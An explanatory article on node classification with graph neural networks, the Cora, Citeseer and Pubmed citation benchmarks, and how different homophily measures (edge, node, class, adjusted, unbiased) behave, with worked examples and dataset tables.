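# Homophily in graph datasets and what node-classification benchmarks measure

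## Node classification and its standard datasets

Node classification is the machine-learning task of predicting the class of each unlabelled node in a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) with links (edges) between them. The nodes might be scientific papers classified by subject, or website accounts classified as honest or fraudulent. A predictor can use a description of each node, the edges, and the classes of some other nodes. Since about 2017 the usual tools have been graph neural networks (GNNs), models that compute a numerical representation of each node by repeatedly combining the node's representation with those of its neighbours. Researchers often compare these models by their accuracy on a small set of public datasets, the best known being three citation networks called Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. In all three, most edges join nodes of the same class. This tendency, called homophily,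 affects how informative a high score on these datasets is.

### The task

A small example has six machine-learning papers, A to F. The first three are about neural networks and the last three are about genetic algorithms. Seven citations form the edges A-B, A-C, B-C, C-D, D-E, D-F and E-F. Each paper has a row of features, with a 1 for each vocabulary word that occurs in it and a 0 for each that doesn't. Only A and F are labelled with their subjects. The task is to infer the subjects of the other four papers from the features, the edges and the two labels.

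The four unlabelled papers are part of the graph during training, so the classifier can use their words and citations but not their labels. Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2016), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings*, call this setting transductive. In the inductive setting, the classifier must also label nodes that were absent during training. Yang et al. note that transductive methods usually do better because they can use the unlabelled test items during training.

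### Message passing and the GCN layer

Most GNNs share a step called message passing, in which a node gathers its neighbours' representations and combines them with its own. Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, write it in general form as

$$h_v^{l} = \text{UPDATE}\left(h_v^{l-1},\ \text{AGG}\left(\{h_u^{l-1} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

where $h_v^{l}$ is the vector for node $v$ after layer $l$, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. AGG boils the neighbours' vectors down to one, and UPDATE merges the result with the node's own vector. The process starts from the node's features. After the last layer, a classifier turns each vector into a predicted class.

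The version that became the reference point is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One layer of it is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,(A + I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

- $H^{(l)}$ is a matrix with one row per node, holding the nodes' vectors at layer $l$. $H^{(0)}$ is the table of features, $X$.
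- $\hat{A}$ holds the fixed weights with which nodes' vectors are mixed. It is built from $A$, $I$ and $\tilde{D}$.
- $A$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, so that the node's own vector enters the sum.
- $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix with each node's number of neighbours plus one.
- $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights, the only part of the layer that training changes. All nodes share it.
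- $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

For a single node $v$, this means adding up the vectors of $v$ and its neighbours, with the vector of each node $u$ divided by $\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}$, where $\tilde{d}$ is a node's entry in $\tilde{D}$. The sum is roughly an average that gives less weight to neighbours with many links.

Suppose that, of the six papers, only A and C contain the word "backpropagation". One round of averaging, before the weights are applied, gives the word a value of 0.62 in A, 0.62 in B, 0.54 in C, 0.25 in D, and 0 in E and F. B does not contain the word, but it has the same value as A because both of its neighbours contain it. D's smaller value comes from its one citation link across subjects. A cut-off of 0.4 on this value sorts all six papers correctly, whereas the same cut-off on the raw words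 would have put B with the genetic algorithms papers.

Kipf and Welling's standard model stacks two such layers:

$$Z = \text{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\ \text{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right)$$

A prediction therefore depends on nodes up to two steps away. Softmax turns the final numbers into class probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability of the correct class falls. Only labelled nodes contribute to the penalty, but the features of unlabelled nodes affect it through $\hat{A}$. Kipf and Welling also tried up to ten layers and got their best results with two or three.

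Three other models are often compared with the GCN. GraphSAGE, from *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017), concatenates a node's own vector with a summary of its neighbours, so that separate weights apply to each. The graph attention network (GAT), from *Graph Attention Networks* by Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), replaces the GCN's fixed, degree-based weights with weights that the model learns for each pair of neighbours. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) drops $\hat{A}$ and classifies each node from its own features alone, so it is a natural baseline for testing whether the edges contribute anything.

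### Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed

Cora and Citeseer took their present form in 2008 as test data for collective classification, an older line of work on labelling linked items jointly. Both consist of computer science publications, with Cora limited to machine-learning papers. Words were reduced to their stems, and stop words such as "the" and words that occurred in fewer than ten documents were removed. *Query-driven Active Surveying for Collective Classification* (Namata, London and colleagues, 2012) introduced Pubmed, a collection of articles on diabetes from the PubMed database of medical literature.

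In Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. Citations have a direction, but researchers usually ignore it. The class is the paper's topic, which in Pubmed is the type of diabetes the paper is about. The node features in Cora and Citeseer record only whether each word is present in the paper, while those in Pubmed are TF-IDF weights, which are word frequencies scaled down for words that appear in many documents.

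| Dataset | Papers (nodes) | Citations (edges) | Word features | Classes | Training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | 140 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 | 120 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 60 |

Papers report somewhat different edge counts for the same dataset. *SPR* (2026), a paper on graph models that transfer between datasets, lists 10,556 edges for Cora because it counts each edge once in each direction. Luo and colleagues list half that number, 5,278, which is still slightly below the original 5,429.

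The training sets are small by design. Yang and colleagues drew 20 papers at random from each class as labelled examples and 1,000 more as a test set, and left the rest unlabelled. Kipf and Welling kept this split and added a validation set of 500 labelled papers, which they used only to choose settings such as the number of hidden units and to decide when to stop training. Their version became the standard split. Its training set contains 5.2% of Cora's papers and 0.3% of Pubmed's. Pubmed's validation set has eight times as many labels as its training set.

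### How the GCN made them the standard test

All three datasets were in circulation before the GCN, and Yang and colleagues had already used them together. The GCN paper, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2017, added a simple model with a striking table of results. These are the accuracies it reported on the citation networks, in percent:

| Method | Input | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed |
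|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | features only | 46.5 | 55.1 | 71.4 |
| Label propagation | edges and known labels only | 45.3 | 68.0 | 63.0 |
| Iterative classification | features, edges | 69.1 | 75.1 | 73.9 |
| Planetoid | features, edges | 64.7 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| GCN | features, edges | 70.3 | 81.5 | 79.0 |

Planetoid is Yang and colleagues' own method. Iterative classification, which dates from 2003, predicts labels from the features and then repeatedly revises each prediction using the neighbours' current ones. The GCN beat both on all three graphs and trained faster than Planetoid on two of them. Its lead over the best earlier method was 5.8 points on Cora, but only 1.8 on Pubmed and 1.2 on Citeseer, or 18 and 12 papers in a test set of 1,000. In 2024, Luo and colleagues improved on the GCN's 2016 scores by retuning it, reaching 85.1% on Cora.

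Anyone with a new model now had a short list of datasets, a fixed split and a score to beat. The example in Kipf and Welling's released code also loads citation data, so newcomers who ran it were already working with these graphs. By October 2017, Veličković and colleagues were calling Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed "established" benchmarks. The datasets were still in use in 2026. SPR (June) tests on all three, and *Uncovering Semantic Hierarchies in Text-Attributed Graphs via Variational EM-based LLM-GNN Synergy* (October) uses Cora and Citeseer, with the titles and abstracts of the papers in the graphs as text.

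### Homophily

Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to be similar. Zhu, Heimann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of friends, who tend to be close in age or political belief. Heterophily is the absence or reverse of homophily. In a dating network, most links join people of opposite gender, so if gender is the class, most edges run between classes. Fraudsters on a shopping site are more likely to connect to accomplices than to other fraudsters.

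Whether a graph is homophilous depends on the labels as much as on the edges. The same dating network might be strongly homophilous if the class were the user's home town. Citation graphs with topic labels are homophilous because researchers mostly cite work in their own area, and the label names that area. Similar reasoning applies to co-authorship and co-purchase graphs, which often appear alongside citation networks. In co-authorship graphs, nodes are authors, edges are joint papers, and the class is the author's field, which co-authors usually share. In co-purchase graphs, nodes are products, edges link products that customers often buy together, and the class is the product category. Products bought together often serve the same purpose, and shops tend to put such products in the same category.

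Namata and colleagues found that linked documents had a strong tendency to share a topic in Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, but a much weaker one in a graph of Wikipedia articles. They thought this was probably because Wikipedia articles often link to many unrelated ones.

Much of the earlier work on graph learning assumed homophily and penalized models for giving linked nodes different predictions. Kipf and Welling objected that "graph edges need not necessarily encode node similarity", and thought the assumption was the most likely reason those methods did worse than theirs. The objection is reasonable, but linked papers in the citation networks mostly share a class, so the GCN's better results there cannot show that it copes better when the assumption fails. Their fourth dataset, NELL, was a knowledge graph rather than a citation network, but it was never as widely used. Platonov, Babenko and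 colleagues (2022) write in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* that early GNN research as a whole concentrated on homophilous graphs.

### What a higher score is evidence of

A typical paper in this field proposes a model, reports somewhat higher accuracy than earlier models on datasets like these, and presents the difference as evidence that the model is better. That conclusion follows if a high score requires the abilities in which the models differ. But if one easily learned pattern is enough, such as "a paper is probably about whatever its neighbours are about", good and bad models may score alike, and the small gaps between them may have nothing to do with those abilities.

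Testing models only on homophilous graphs can miss large differences between them. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues built a synthetic version of Cora in which they could set the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. With that share at 70%, the GCN scored 84.5%, GAT 84.0% and GraphSAGE 85.1%. At 10%, the GCN fell to 37.1% and GAT to 33.1%, while GraphSAGE scored 72.9%, more than 35 points above the GCN. The MLP, which ignores the edges, beat all three with 74.9%. These results do not establish that GCNs fail on heterophilous graphs in general, and Luo and colleagues later got strong results from well-tuned GCNs on several real ones.

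The inference can also fail because the baseline is weak. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) collected results from 885 papers and argues that it is often difficult to tell whether a reported gain comes from a better architecture or from a weakly tuned or outdated baseline. The GCN paper contains a small example. Its MLP scored 46.5% on Citeseer, so the edges appear to add almost 24 points to the GCN's accuracy. But Yang and colleagues had already reported 57.2% from a linear classifier on the same word features and the same split, and the gain over that baseline is 13 points.

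## How homophily is measured and why the measures disagree

Every common measure of homophily compares the classes of the nodes at the two ends of edges. The simplest measures give the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. Others subtract the matches expected by chance, which leaves some datasets with a score near zero. None of the measures below uses the node features.

### Four measures on one small graph

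This example uses the same six papers as the earlier one. Papers A to C are on neural networks, papers D to F are on genetic algorithms, and there are seven citations among them.

Edge homophily is the fraction of edges whose two ends have the same class:

$$h_{\text{edge}} = \frac{|\{\{u,v\} \in E : y_u = y_v\}|}{|E|}$$

where $E$ is the set of edges and $y_v$ is the class of node $v$. Every citation except C-D joins two papers on the same subject, so edge homophily is 6/7, or 0.86.

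Node homophily is the fraction of a node's neighbours that share its class, averaged over all $n$ nodes:

$$h_{\text{node}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{v} \frac{|\{u \in N(v) : y_u = y_v\}|}{d(v)}$$

where $d(v)$ is the number of neighbours of $v$. The fraction is 1 for A, B, E and F. C and D each have one neighbour out of three on the other subject, so their fraction is 2/3. The average is 0.89. It differs from edge homophily because every node has the same weight here, however many links it has.

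Class homophily is a correction that Lim and colleagues proposed in 2021 without naming it. The name comes from Luan, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks*. For $C$ classes, the formula is

$$h_{\text{class}} = \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{k=1}^{C} \left[ h_k - \frac{n_k}{n} \right]_+, \qquad h_k = \frac{\sum_{v : y_v = k} |\{u \in N(v) : y_u = k\}|}{D_k}$$

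Here $n_k$ is the number of nodes in class $k$, and $D_k$ is the sum of their degrees, which counts the edge ends in the class. $h_k$ is the share of those edge ends that lead to a node in the same class. The formula subtracts the class's share of all nodes from $h_k$, and the plus sign means that negative results become zero. In the example, each subject has seven edge ends, six of which lead to a paper on the same subject. That gives 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36 for each subject, and 0.71 in total.

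Adjusted homophily starts from edge homophily and corrects it for chance:

$$h_{\text{adj}} = \frac{h_{\text{edge}} - \sum_k \left(D_k / 2|E|\right)^2}{1 - \sum_k \left(D_k / 2|E|\right)^2}$$

The sum in this formula is the chance agreement, the fraction of edges expected to join nodes of the same class if every edge were cut in half and the halves rejoined at random. Each half would meet an end of class $k$ with probability of about $D_k/2|E|$, the class's share of all edge ends, so about the square of that share of edges would join two nodes of class $k$. The sum adds these squares over all classes. The denominator rescales the result so that a graph with only matching edges scores 1. In the example, each subject has 7 of the 14 edge ends, so chance agreement is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and adjusted homophily is (0.86 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.71.

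So far the measures give similar results. Now suppose the citations stay the same, but only F is about genetic algorithms and the other five papers are about neural networks.

| Measure | Three papers on each subject | Five papers and one |
|---|---|---|
| Edge homophily | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Node homophily | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Class homophily | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Adjusted homophily | 0.71 | −0.17 |

Edge homophily is still 0.71, although the only genetic algorithms paper has no other paper in its class to link to, which makes this an extreme case. Neural networks papers hold 12 of the 14 edge ends, so random wiring would make about 76% of edges match, slightly more than the actual 71%. Adjusted homophily is therefore negative. *When Do Graph Neural Networks Help with Node Classification?* (Luan, Hua and colleagues, 2023) incorrectly lists it among measures that all lie between 0 and 1.

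### Assortativity, modularity and Cohen's kappa

Adjusted homophily is a newer name for the assortativity coefficient, which Mark Newman published in 2003. The coefficient can describe mixing by any property of the nodes, and people often apply it to degree to see whether well-connected nodes link to each other. It becomes the formula above when applied to classes on an undirected graph.

It is easiest to see this from a table of classes against classes. Let $c_{ij}$ be the share of edges that run from class $i$ to class $j$, counting each edge once in each direction, and let $a_i$ be the sum of row $i$, which equals $D_i/2|E|$. Then

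$$h_{\text{adj}} = \frac{\sum_i c_{ii} - \sum_i a_i^2}{1 - \sum_i a_i^2}$$

With three papers on each subject, both diagonal entries are 3/7, both off-diagonal entries are 1/14, and each row adds up to 1/2.

The numerator of this fraction is modularity in its usual form. Newman and Girvan introduced modularity in 2004 to judge how well a proposed division into communities fits a network. For the six papers, modularity is 0.36. It omits the denominator because people mostly use it to compare divisions of one graph. People use homophily to compare different graphs, whose chance agreement differs, so Platonov and colleagues consider it essential to rescale by the denominator.

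Cohen's kappa also leads to this formula. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what one would expect from how often each uses each label. To apply it to a graph, we take every edge in both directions and treat the class at one end as the true label and the class at the other as a prediction. The accuracy of these predictions is edge homophily, and their kappa and Matthews correlation coefficient (another common score for classifiers) both equal adjusted homophily. Edge homophily can therefore be high simply because one class is very common, as accuracy can.

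Some classification scores are poor measures of homophily. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class, has a chance value of $1/C$ for $C$ classes. This doesn't matter when comparing classifiers on the same dataset, but it means the scores can't be compared between graphs with different numbers of classes.

Despite this long history, Platonov and colleagues knew of only one earlier graph machine learning paper, from 2021, that used the coefficient to measure homophily.

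### What a measure should satisfy

To choose between the measures, Platonov and colleagues listed five properties a good measure should have and determined which measures have each property.

| Property | Edge | Node | Class | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal agreement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Minimal agreement | yes | yes | no | no |
| Constant baseline | no | no | no | yes |
| Empty class tolerance | yes | yes | no | yes |
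| Monotonicity | yes | no | no | only above a threshold |

A measure has **maximal agreement** if it gives the same top value to every graph whose edges all connect nodes of the same class, and to no other graph. All four measures have this property, with a top value of 1.

**Minimal agreement** likewise requires that all graphs with no matching edges, and only those, share one lowest value. Class homophily fails because its lowest value, 0, also occurs in many graphs with matching edges, such as the relabelled six papers. Adjusted homophily fails because its lowest value depends on the classes. For three nodes, all of different classes and all linked to each other, it is −0.50. For four such nodes it is −0.33, although neither graph has a matching edge.

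**Constant baseline** means that a measure should give roughly the same low value to all graphs whose edges are unrelated to their classes, whatever the number and size of the classes. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives an example with two randomly wired graphs, each with 100 nodes and two classes. The expected edge homophily is 0.5 if the classes have 50 nodes each, and 0.96 if they have 98 and 2. The expected adjusted homophily is 0 for both graphs.

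The proof for adjusted homophily uses the same configuration model, which rejoins half-edges at random. The expected share of matching edges equals the chance agreement except for an error of order $1/|E|$. The variance of the number of matching edges grows no faster than $|E|$, so the share typically differs from its expected value by about $1/\sqrt{|E|}$, which shrinks to zero as the graph grows. The proof requires only that no class has almost all the edge ends, because the denominator would then also shrink towards zero.

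A homophily measure has **empty class tolerance** if adding a class with no nodes to the list of labels doesn't change its value. This matters when comparing datasets with different numbers of classes. Class homophily lacks this property because an empty class has no edge ends, so calculating that class's term requires dividing by zero.

**Monotonicity** means that adding an edge within a class raises the measure and adding an edge between classes lowers it. Node homophily mildly violates this. If two nodes of the same class already have only same-class neighbours, linking them leaves each node's fraction of same-class neighbours at 1, so the measure stays the same.

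Adjusted homophily has a more awkward failure, because its value can move in the wrong direction. Adding an edge within a class always raises it, but adding an edge between classes can raise it too. In an example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova, a graph with four classes has eleven edges: eight join classes 3 and 4, one lies inside class 3, one lies inside class 4, and one joins classes 1 and 2. Its adjusted homophily is −0.40. Deleting the edge between classes 1 and 2 should raise the value, but lowers it to −0.60. Only two classes then have any edges, so the agreement expected by chance rises from 0.42 to 0.50, which outweighs the small rise in the share of edges that join nodes of the same class.

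Platonov and colleagues proved that this cannot happen when adjusted homophily is above $s/(s+1)$, where $s$ is the chance agreement. The threshold is always below 0.5, so the problem does not affect clearly homophilous graphs.

### A graph on which class homophily fails

Class homophily was meant to solve the problem of unequal classes, but it fails the constant baseline too. One reason is that it estimates chance from the number of nodes in a class, not from the number of edges those nodes have. Suppose two classes are the same size, nodes in one have three times as many edges as nodes in the other, and the wiring is random. Three quarters of all edge ends then belong to the well-connected class, so about three quarters of its nodes' neighbours are in the same class, whereas the formula sets the chance level at half. Class homophily is therefore about 0.25, although the graph has no homophily.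 As the difference in degree grows, it approaches 0.5.

The other reason is the rule that sets negative terms to zero. Platonov and colleagues show the effect with a graph in which $r$ red nodes form a clique and each red node is also linked to its own $r - 1$ blue nodes, which have no other links. Each red node has as many blue neighbours as red ones, and blue nodes have no blue neighbours, so the graph is not intuitively homophilous.

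The graph has $r^2$ nodes, of which $r$ are red. Half of the red nodes' links stay within their class, and red nodes make up a share $1/r$ of the graph, so the red term is $1/2 - 1/r$. The blue term is $0 - (r-1)/r$, which is strongly negative, but the formula replaces it with zero. The result is

$$h_{\text{class}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{r}$$

This is 0.25 for $r = 4$, 0.40 for $r = 10$ and 0.49 for $r = 100$. Edge homophily is 1/3 for every $r$, because one edge in three joins nodes of the same class. Two thirds of the edge ends are at red nodes, so chance agreement is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, and adjusted homophily is (1/3 − 5/9)/(4/9) = −0.5 for every $r$.

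Removing the rule about negative terms would give class homophily a constant baseline, but it would still lack minimal agreement, empty class tolerance and monotonicity.

### The correction on real datasets

Researchers now often use the two-class Questions dataset as a test of heterophily. Its edge homophily is 0.84, higher than Cora's 0.81, but its adjusted homophily is 0.02.

One can recover the chance agreement from the two published values by rearranging the formula:

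$$\text{chance agreement} = \frac{h_{\text{edge}} - h_{\text{adj}}}{1 - h_{\text{adj}}} = \frac{0.8396 - 0.0207}{1 - 0.0207} = 0.836$$

Random wiring would make nearly 84% of the edges match. With only two classes, this means that about 91% of all edge ends belong to the larger class. The real graph has 153,540 edges, and about 500 more of them match than random wiring would produce.

The same calculation for Cora gives a chance agreement of 0.17, since Cora has seven classes and none of them dominates. The actual agreement is 0.81, and the correction lowers it only to 0.77.

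These are the values for a range of datasets. The first four measures are from Platonov and colleagues. The last column is unbiased homophily, a newer measure that Mironov and Prokhorenkova proposed and computed for most of the same graphs.

| Dataset | Classes | Edge | Node | Class | Adjusted | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Citeseer | 6 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
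| Pubmed | 3 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Coauthor-CS | 15 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 5 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Amazon-Computers | 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Amazon-Photo | 8 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 40 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.59 | – |
| ogbn-products | 47 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.79 | – |
| GitHub | 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
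| Questions | 2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Minesweeper | 2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Genius | 2 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 5 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Actor | 5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Roman-Empire | 18 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.49 |

The citation, co-authorship and co-purchase graphs remain homophilous under every correction, so the usual description of Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed as homophilous is sound. This includes two larger graphs from the Open Graph Benchmark, the citation graph ogbn-arxiv and the co-purchase graph ogbn-products. The two-class graphs change most. All of them look homophilous by edge or node homophily, but GitHub, a network of software developers, keeps less than half of its edge homophily after the correction, and Questions, Minesweeper and Genius keep almost none.

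The table also shows a large gap for ogbn-products, where adjusted homophily is 0.79 but class homophily is 0.46. Chance explains little of this gap. Class homophily gives each of the 47 product categories equal weight, however few products it has. The low value implies that, in the average category, less than half of the links are to products in the same category. The share must be far larger in the categories with the most links, since 81% of all edges connect products in the same category.

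How often would the choice of measure change which of two graphs seems more homophilous? Mironov and Prokhorenkova sampled 1,000 pairs of molecular graphs from a collection called AIDS, taking the type of atom as the class, and ranked each pair by all four measures. Edge and node homophily agreed on 91% of the pairs. Edge and adjusted homophily agreed on 73%, and edge and class homophily on 60%. In another collection of molecules, MUTAG, class homophily agreed with edge homophily on only 30% of the pairs. (A tie under one measure but not under the other counted as disagreement.)

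The measures agreed more often on real node-classification datasets. Edge homophily ranked 81% of the pairs the same way as adjusted homophily, and class homophily ranked 92% the same way. This is probably because these datasets differ so much that almost any measure can tell them apart.

### Unbiased homophily

When Platonov and colleagues recommended adjusted homophily, they left open whether any measure could have all five properties. Mironov and Prokhorenkova found one for undirected graphs. In terms of the table of shares $c_{ij}$, unbiased homophily is

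$$h_{\text{unb}} = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}, \qquad P = \sum_{i<j} \sqrt{c_{ii} c_{jj}}, \qquad Q = \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}$$

Both sums run over all pairs of classes. $Q$ adds up the edges between the two classes of each pair, and $P$ depends only on the edges inside them. If the wiring is random, $c_{ii}$ is $a_i^2$, $c_{jj}$ is $a_j^2$ and $c_{ij}$ is $a_i a_j$. The square root then equals $c_{ij}$, so $P$ equals $Q$ and the fraction is zero. If all edges match, the graph is perfectly homophilous, $Q$ is zero and the fraction is 1. If none match, the graph is perfectly heterophilous, $P$ is zero and the fraction is −1.

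Monotonicity follows from simple arithmetic. An additional edge inside a class adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator, and this raises any fraction below 1. Removing an edge between classes adds to the numerator and subtracts the same amount from the denominator, which raises the fraction as well. (The shares also change because the total number of edges changes, but that rescales both lines equally and cancels out.)

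For computation there is an equivalent form that needs only the share of edges inside each class. (These shares add up to edge homophily.)

$$h_{\text{unb}} = \frac{T - 1}{T + 1 - 2h_{\text{edge}}}, \qquad T = \Big(\sum_i \sqrt{c_{ii}}\Big)^2$$

For the six papers with three on each subject, it gives 0.71, the same as adjusted homophily.

Adjusted homophily and unbiased homophily disagree on graphs with few matching edges. For example, a graph of six nodes that are all linked to each other has 15 edges. If each node has its own class, no edges match and unbiased homophily is −1. If there are three classes of two nodes each, 3 edges match and unbiased homophily is −0.33. Adjusted homophily is −0.2 in both cases.

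The same effect explains the values for Roman-Empire, a graph in which the nodes are words in a text and the classes are their grammatical roles. Fewer than 5% of its edges connect nodes of the same class. Its adjusted homophily of −0.05 is about halfway to the lowest value possible for this graph. Chance agreement is only about 0.09, so adjusted homophily could not fall below about −0.10 even if no edge matched, and a value near zero does not mean that the graph has almost no pattern. Unbiased homophily, at −0.49, is also about halfway to its lower limit, which is −1.

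#### The special case

This form of unbiased homophily fails when at most one class has internal edges, because all the square roots are then zero and the measure is −1 however many edges match. The six relabelled papers form such a graph, since the only genetic algorithms paper cannot link to itself. Five of the seven edges match, but unbiased homophily is −1. The graph made of a clique and leaves also gets −1, although a third of its edges match.

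Mironov and Prokhorenkova add a term for this case in their full definition, $\alpha \min\left(\sum_i \sqrt{c_{ii}},\, 1\right)$ with any positive $\alpha$. With that term, the measure has all the properties without exception, and its value becomes $1 + \alpha$ for perfectly homophilous graphs, $\alpha$ for random graphs and −1 for perfectly heterophilous graphs. They still recommend setting $\alpha$ to zero in practice, because the simpler formula is easier to interpret and real datasets rarely have only one class with internal edges.

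#### How to read the values

Values of unbiased homophily, which is not a share of edges, tend to be higher than people used to edge homophily would expect. With ten equally large classes and evenly spread edges, a graph in which only half the edges connect nodes of the same class has an unbiased homophily of 0.80 and an adjusted homophily of 0.44. The gap between the two measures depends on the number of classes. At the same unbiased value of 0.80, adjusted homophily would be 0.62 with five classes and 0.80 with two. Pubmed and Coauthor-CS have nearly the same edge homophily, 0.80 and 0.81, but their unbiased values are 0.77 and 0.96, largely because Pubmed has 3 classes and Coauthor-CS has 15.

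The five properties do not determine a single formula either. Mironov and Prokhorenkova say that their formula need not be the only one, and they construct a contrived alternative to show that a further requirement is necessary. The alternative equals edge homophily when $\sum_i \sqrt{c_{ii}}$ is above 1, and $\sum_i \sqrt{c_{ii}} - 1$ otherwise. It has all five properties, but on a random graph with two equal classes it is 0, and a tiny increase in the share of matching edges makes it jump to more than 0.5. They therefore also require continuity, so that small changes in the shares $c_{ij}$ cause only small changes in the measure.

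Another proposed repair, from Karimi and Oliveira in 2023, divides each entry of the table by the sizes of the two classes before computing assortativity, to handle unequal classes better. Mironov and Prokhorenkova show that the resulting measure has no constant baseline and lacks fixed values at both ends of the scale.

The choice between adjusted and unbiased homophily matters mostly for graphs with few matching edges. The two measures have the same sign for every dataset in the table that has both values. Adjusted homophily has the advantage of an older, more familiar formula for homophilous graphs, but unbiased homophily is clearly more informative for graphs like Roman-Empire. Neither measures how useful the edges are to a GNN. For that, Platonov and colleagues proposed label informativeness, the share of uncertainty about a node's label that one neighbour's label removes.

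### Why no measure works for directed graphs

All the formulas so far ignore the direction of edges. Mironov and Prokhorenkova proved that on directed graphs some of the desired properties contradict each other, so no formula can satisfy all of them.

Suppose a citation graph has three classes, surveys, theory papers and experimental papers, and the only citations are from surveys to the other two classes. No edge joins two papers of the same class, so minimal agreement requires a measure to give this graph the lowest possible value. If each citation is cut in half and the halves are rejoined at random, citing end to cited end, every citation still runs from a survey to a theory or experimental paper. The original wiring is thus already random with respect to class, so constant baseline requires the measure to give the graph the baseline value. A measure with both properties would therefore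 need a baseline equal to its minimum.

But in other random graphs some edges do match, for instance when two classes cite each other and themselves equally often. Constant baseline requires such a graph to have the baseline value too, while minimal agreement requires a value above the minimum, so the two properties cannot both hold. This conflict doesn't arise in undirected graphs, because the edge ends of any class can be joined to each other, so random wiring always produces some matches.

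Constant baseline also conflicts with monotonicity. An example is a randomly wired graph with four classes, in which class 3 nodes only cite and class 4 nodes are only cited. No edge touching either class joins two nodes of the same class, so monotonicity requires the measure's value to rise when all those edges are deleted. But what remains is a random graph of classes 1 and 2, so constant baseline requires the value to stay the same.

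Mironov and Prokhorenkova suggest two ways to address this problem. The first is to leave the measure undefined for graphs like the one with the surveys. The second is to replace monotonicity with a weaker requirement that rewiring a random subset of the edges should move the value closer to the baseline. They do not offer a finished measure of this kind.

### Three values for one dataset

Even with the same formula, papers can report different values for the same dataset. Cornell is a graph of 183 web pages from a university computer science department, divided into five classes, with hyperlinks as edges. Luan and colleagues (2021) report its edge homophily as 0.5669. *NESS* (Uçar, 2023), a paper on predicting missing links, lists 0.3, a figure taken from an earlier paper by Ma and colleagues. *When Design Rules Break* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) gives 0.13. None of the three papers comments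 on the difference.

The highest value probably comes from self-loops, edges from a page to itself. A self-loop always counts as a match, and the GCN adds one to every node, so they would be easy to include by accident. The arithmetic fits well. If 88 of the 295 edges listed by Luan and colleagues match, edge homophily is 0.30, the value in Uçar's table. Adding 183 self-loops gives 271 matching edges out of 478, or 0.5669.

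Two similar datasets, Texas and Wisconsin, support this explanation. Their 2021 values, 0.4106 and 0.4480, both match to four decimals a whole number of matching edges divided by the number of edges plus the number of nodes (202/492 and 336/750). All three datasets are unlikely to fit this closely by chance. However, without the self-loops, the values would be 0.06 for Texas and 0.17 for Wisconsin, while Uçar lists 0.11 and 0.21, perhaps because some pages in the original files already link to themselves. The explanation also conflicts with the 2021 paper's definitions, which exclude self-loops.

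The gap between 0.30 and 0.13 is harder to explain. It seems to be specific to Cornell, because Sharma and Sharma's values match Uçar's on Texas and differ by only 0.01 on Wisconsin. The removal of self-loops is an unlikely cause. About 57 of the 295 edges would have to be self-loops for the value to fall from 0.30 to 0.13, and removing them would leave 1.3 edges per page. Sharma and Sharma list a mean degree of 1.6, which is 295 edges divided by 183 pages, with each edge counted once.

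Edge direction does not explain the gap either. Two pages that link to each other have two edges in a directed graph but one in an undirected graph, so dropping the direction can change the share of edges that match. But even if all 88 matching links formed mutual pairs and none of the others did, the share would fall only to 18% (44 of 251 edges). The two values must come from different versions of the links or the labels, and it is unclear which version is correct.

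## Why simple smoothing does well on homophilous graphs

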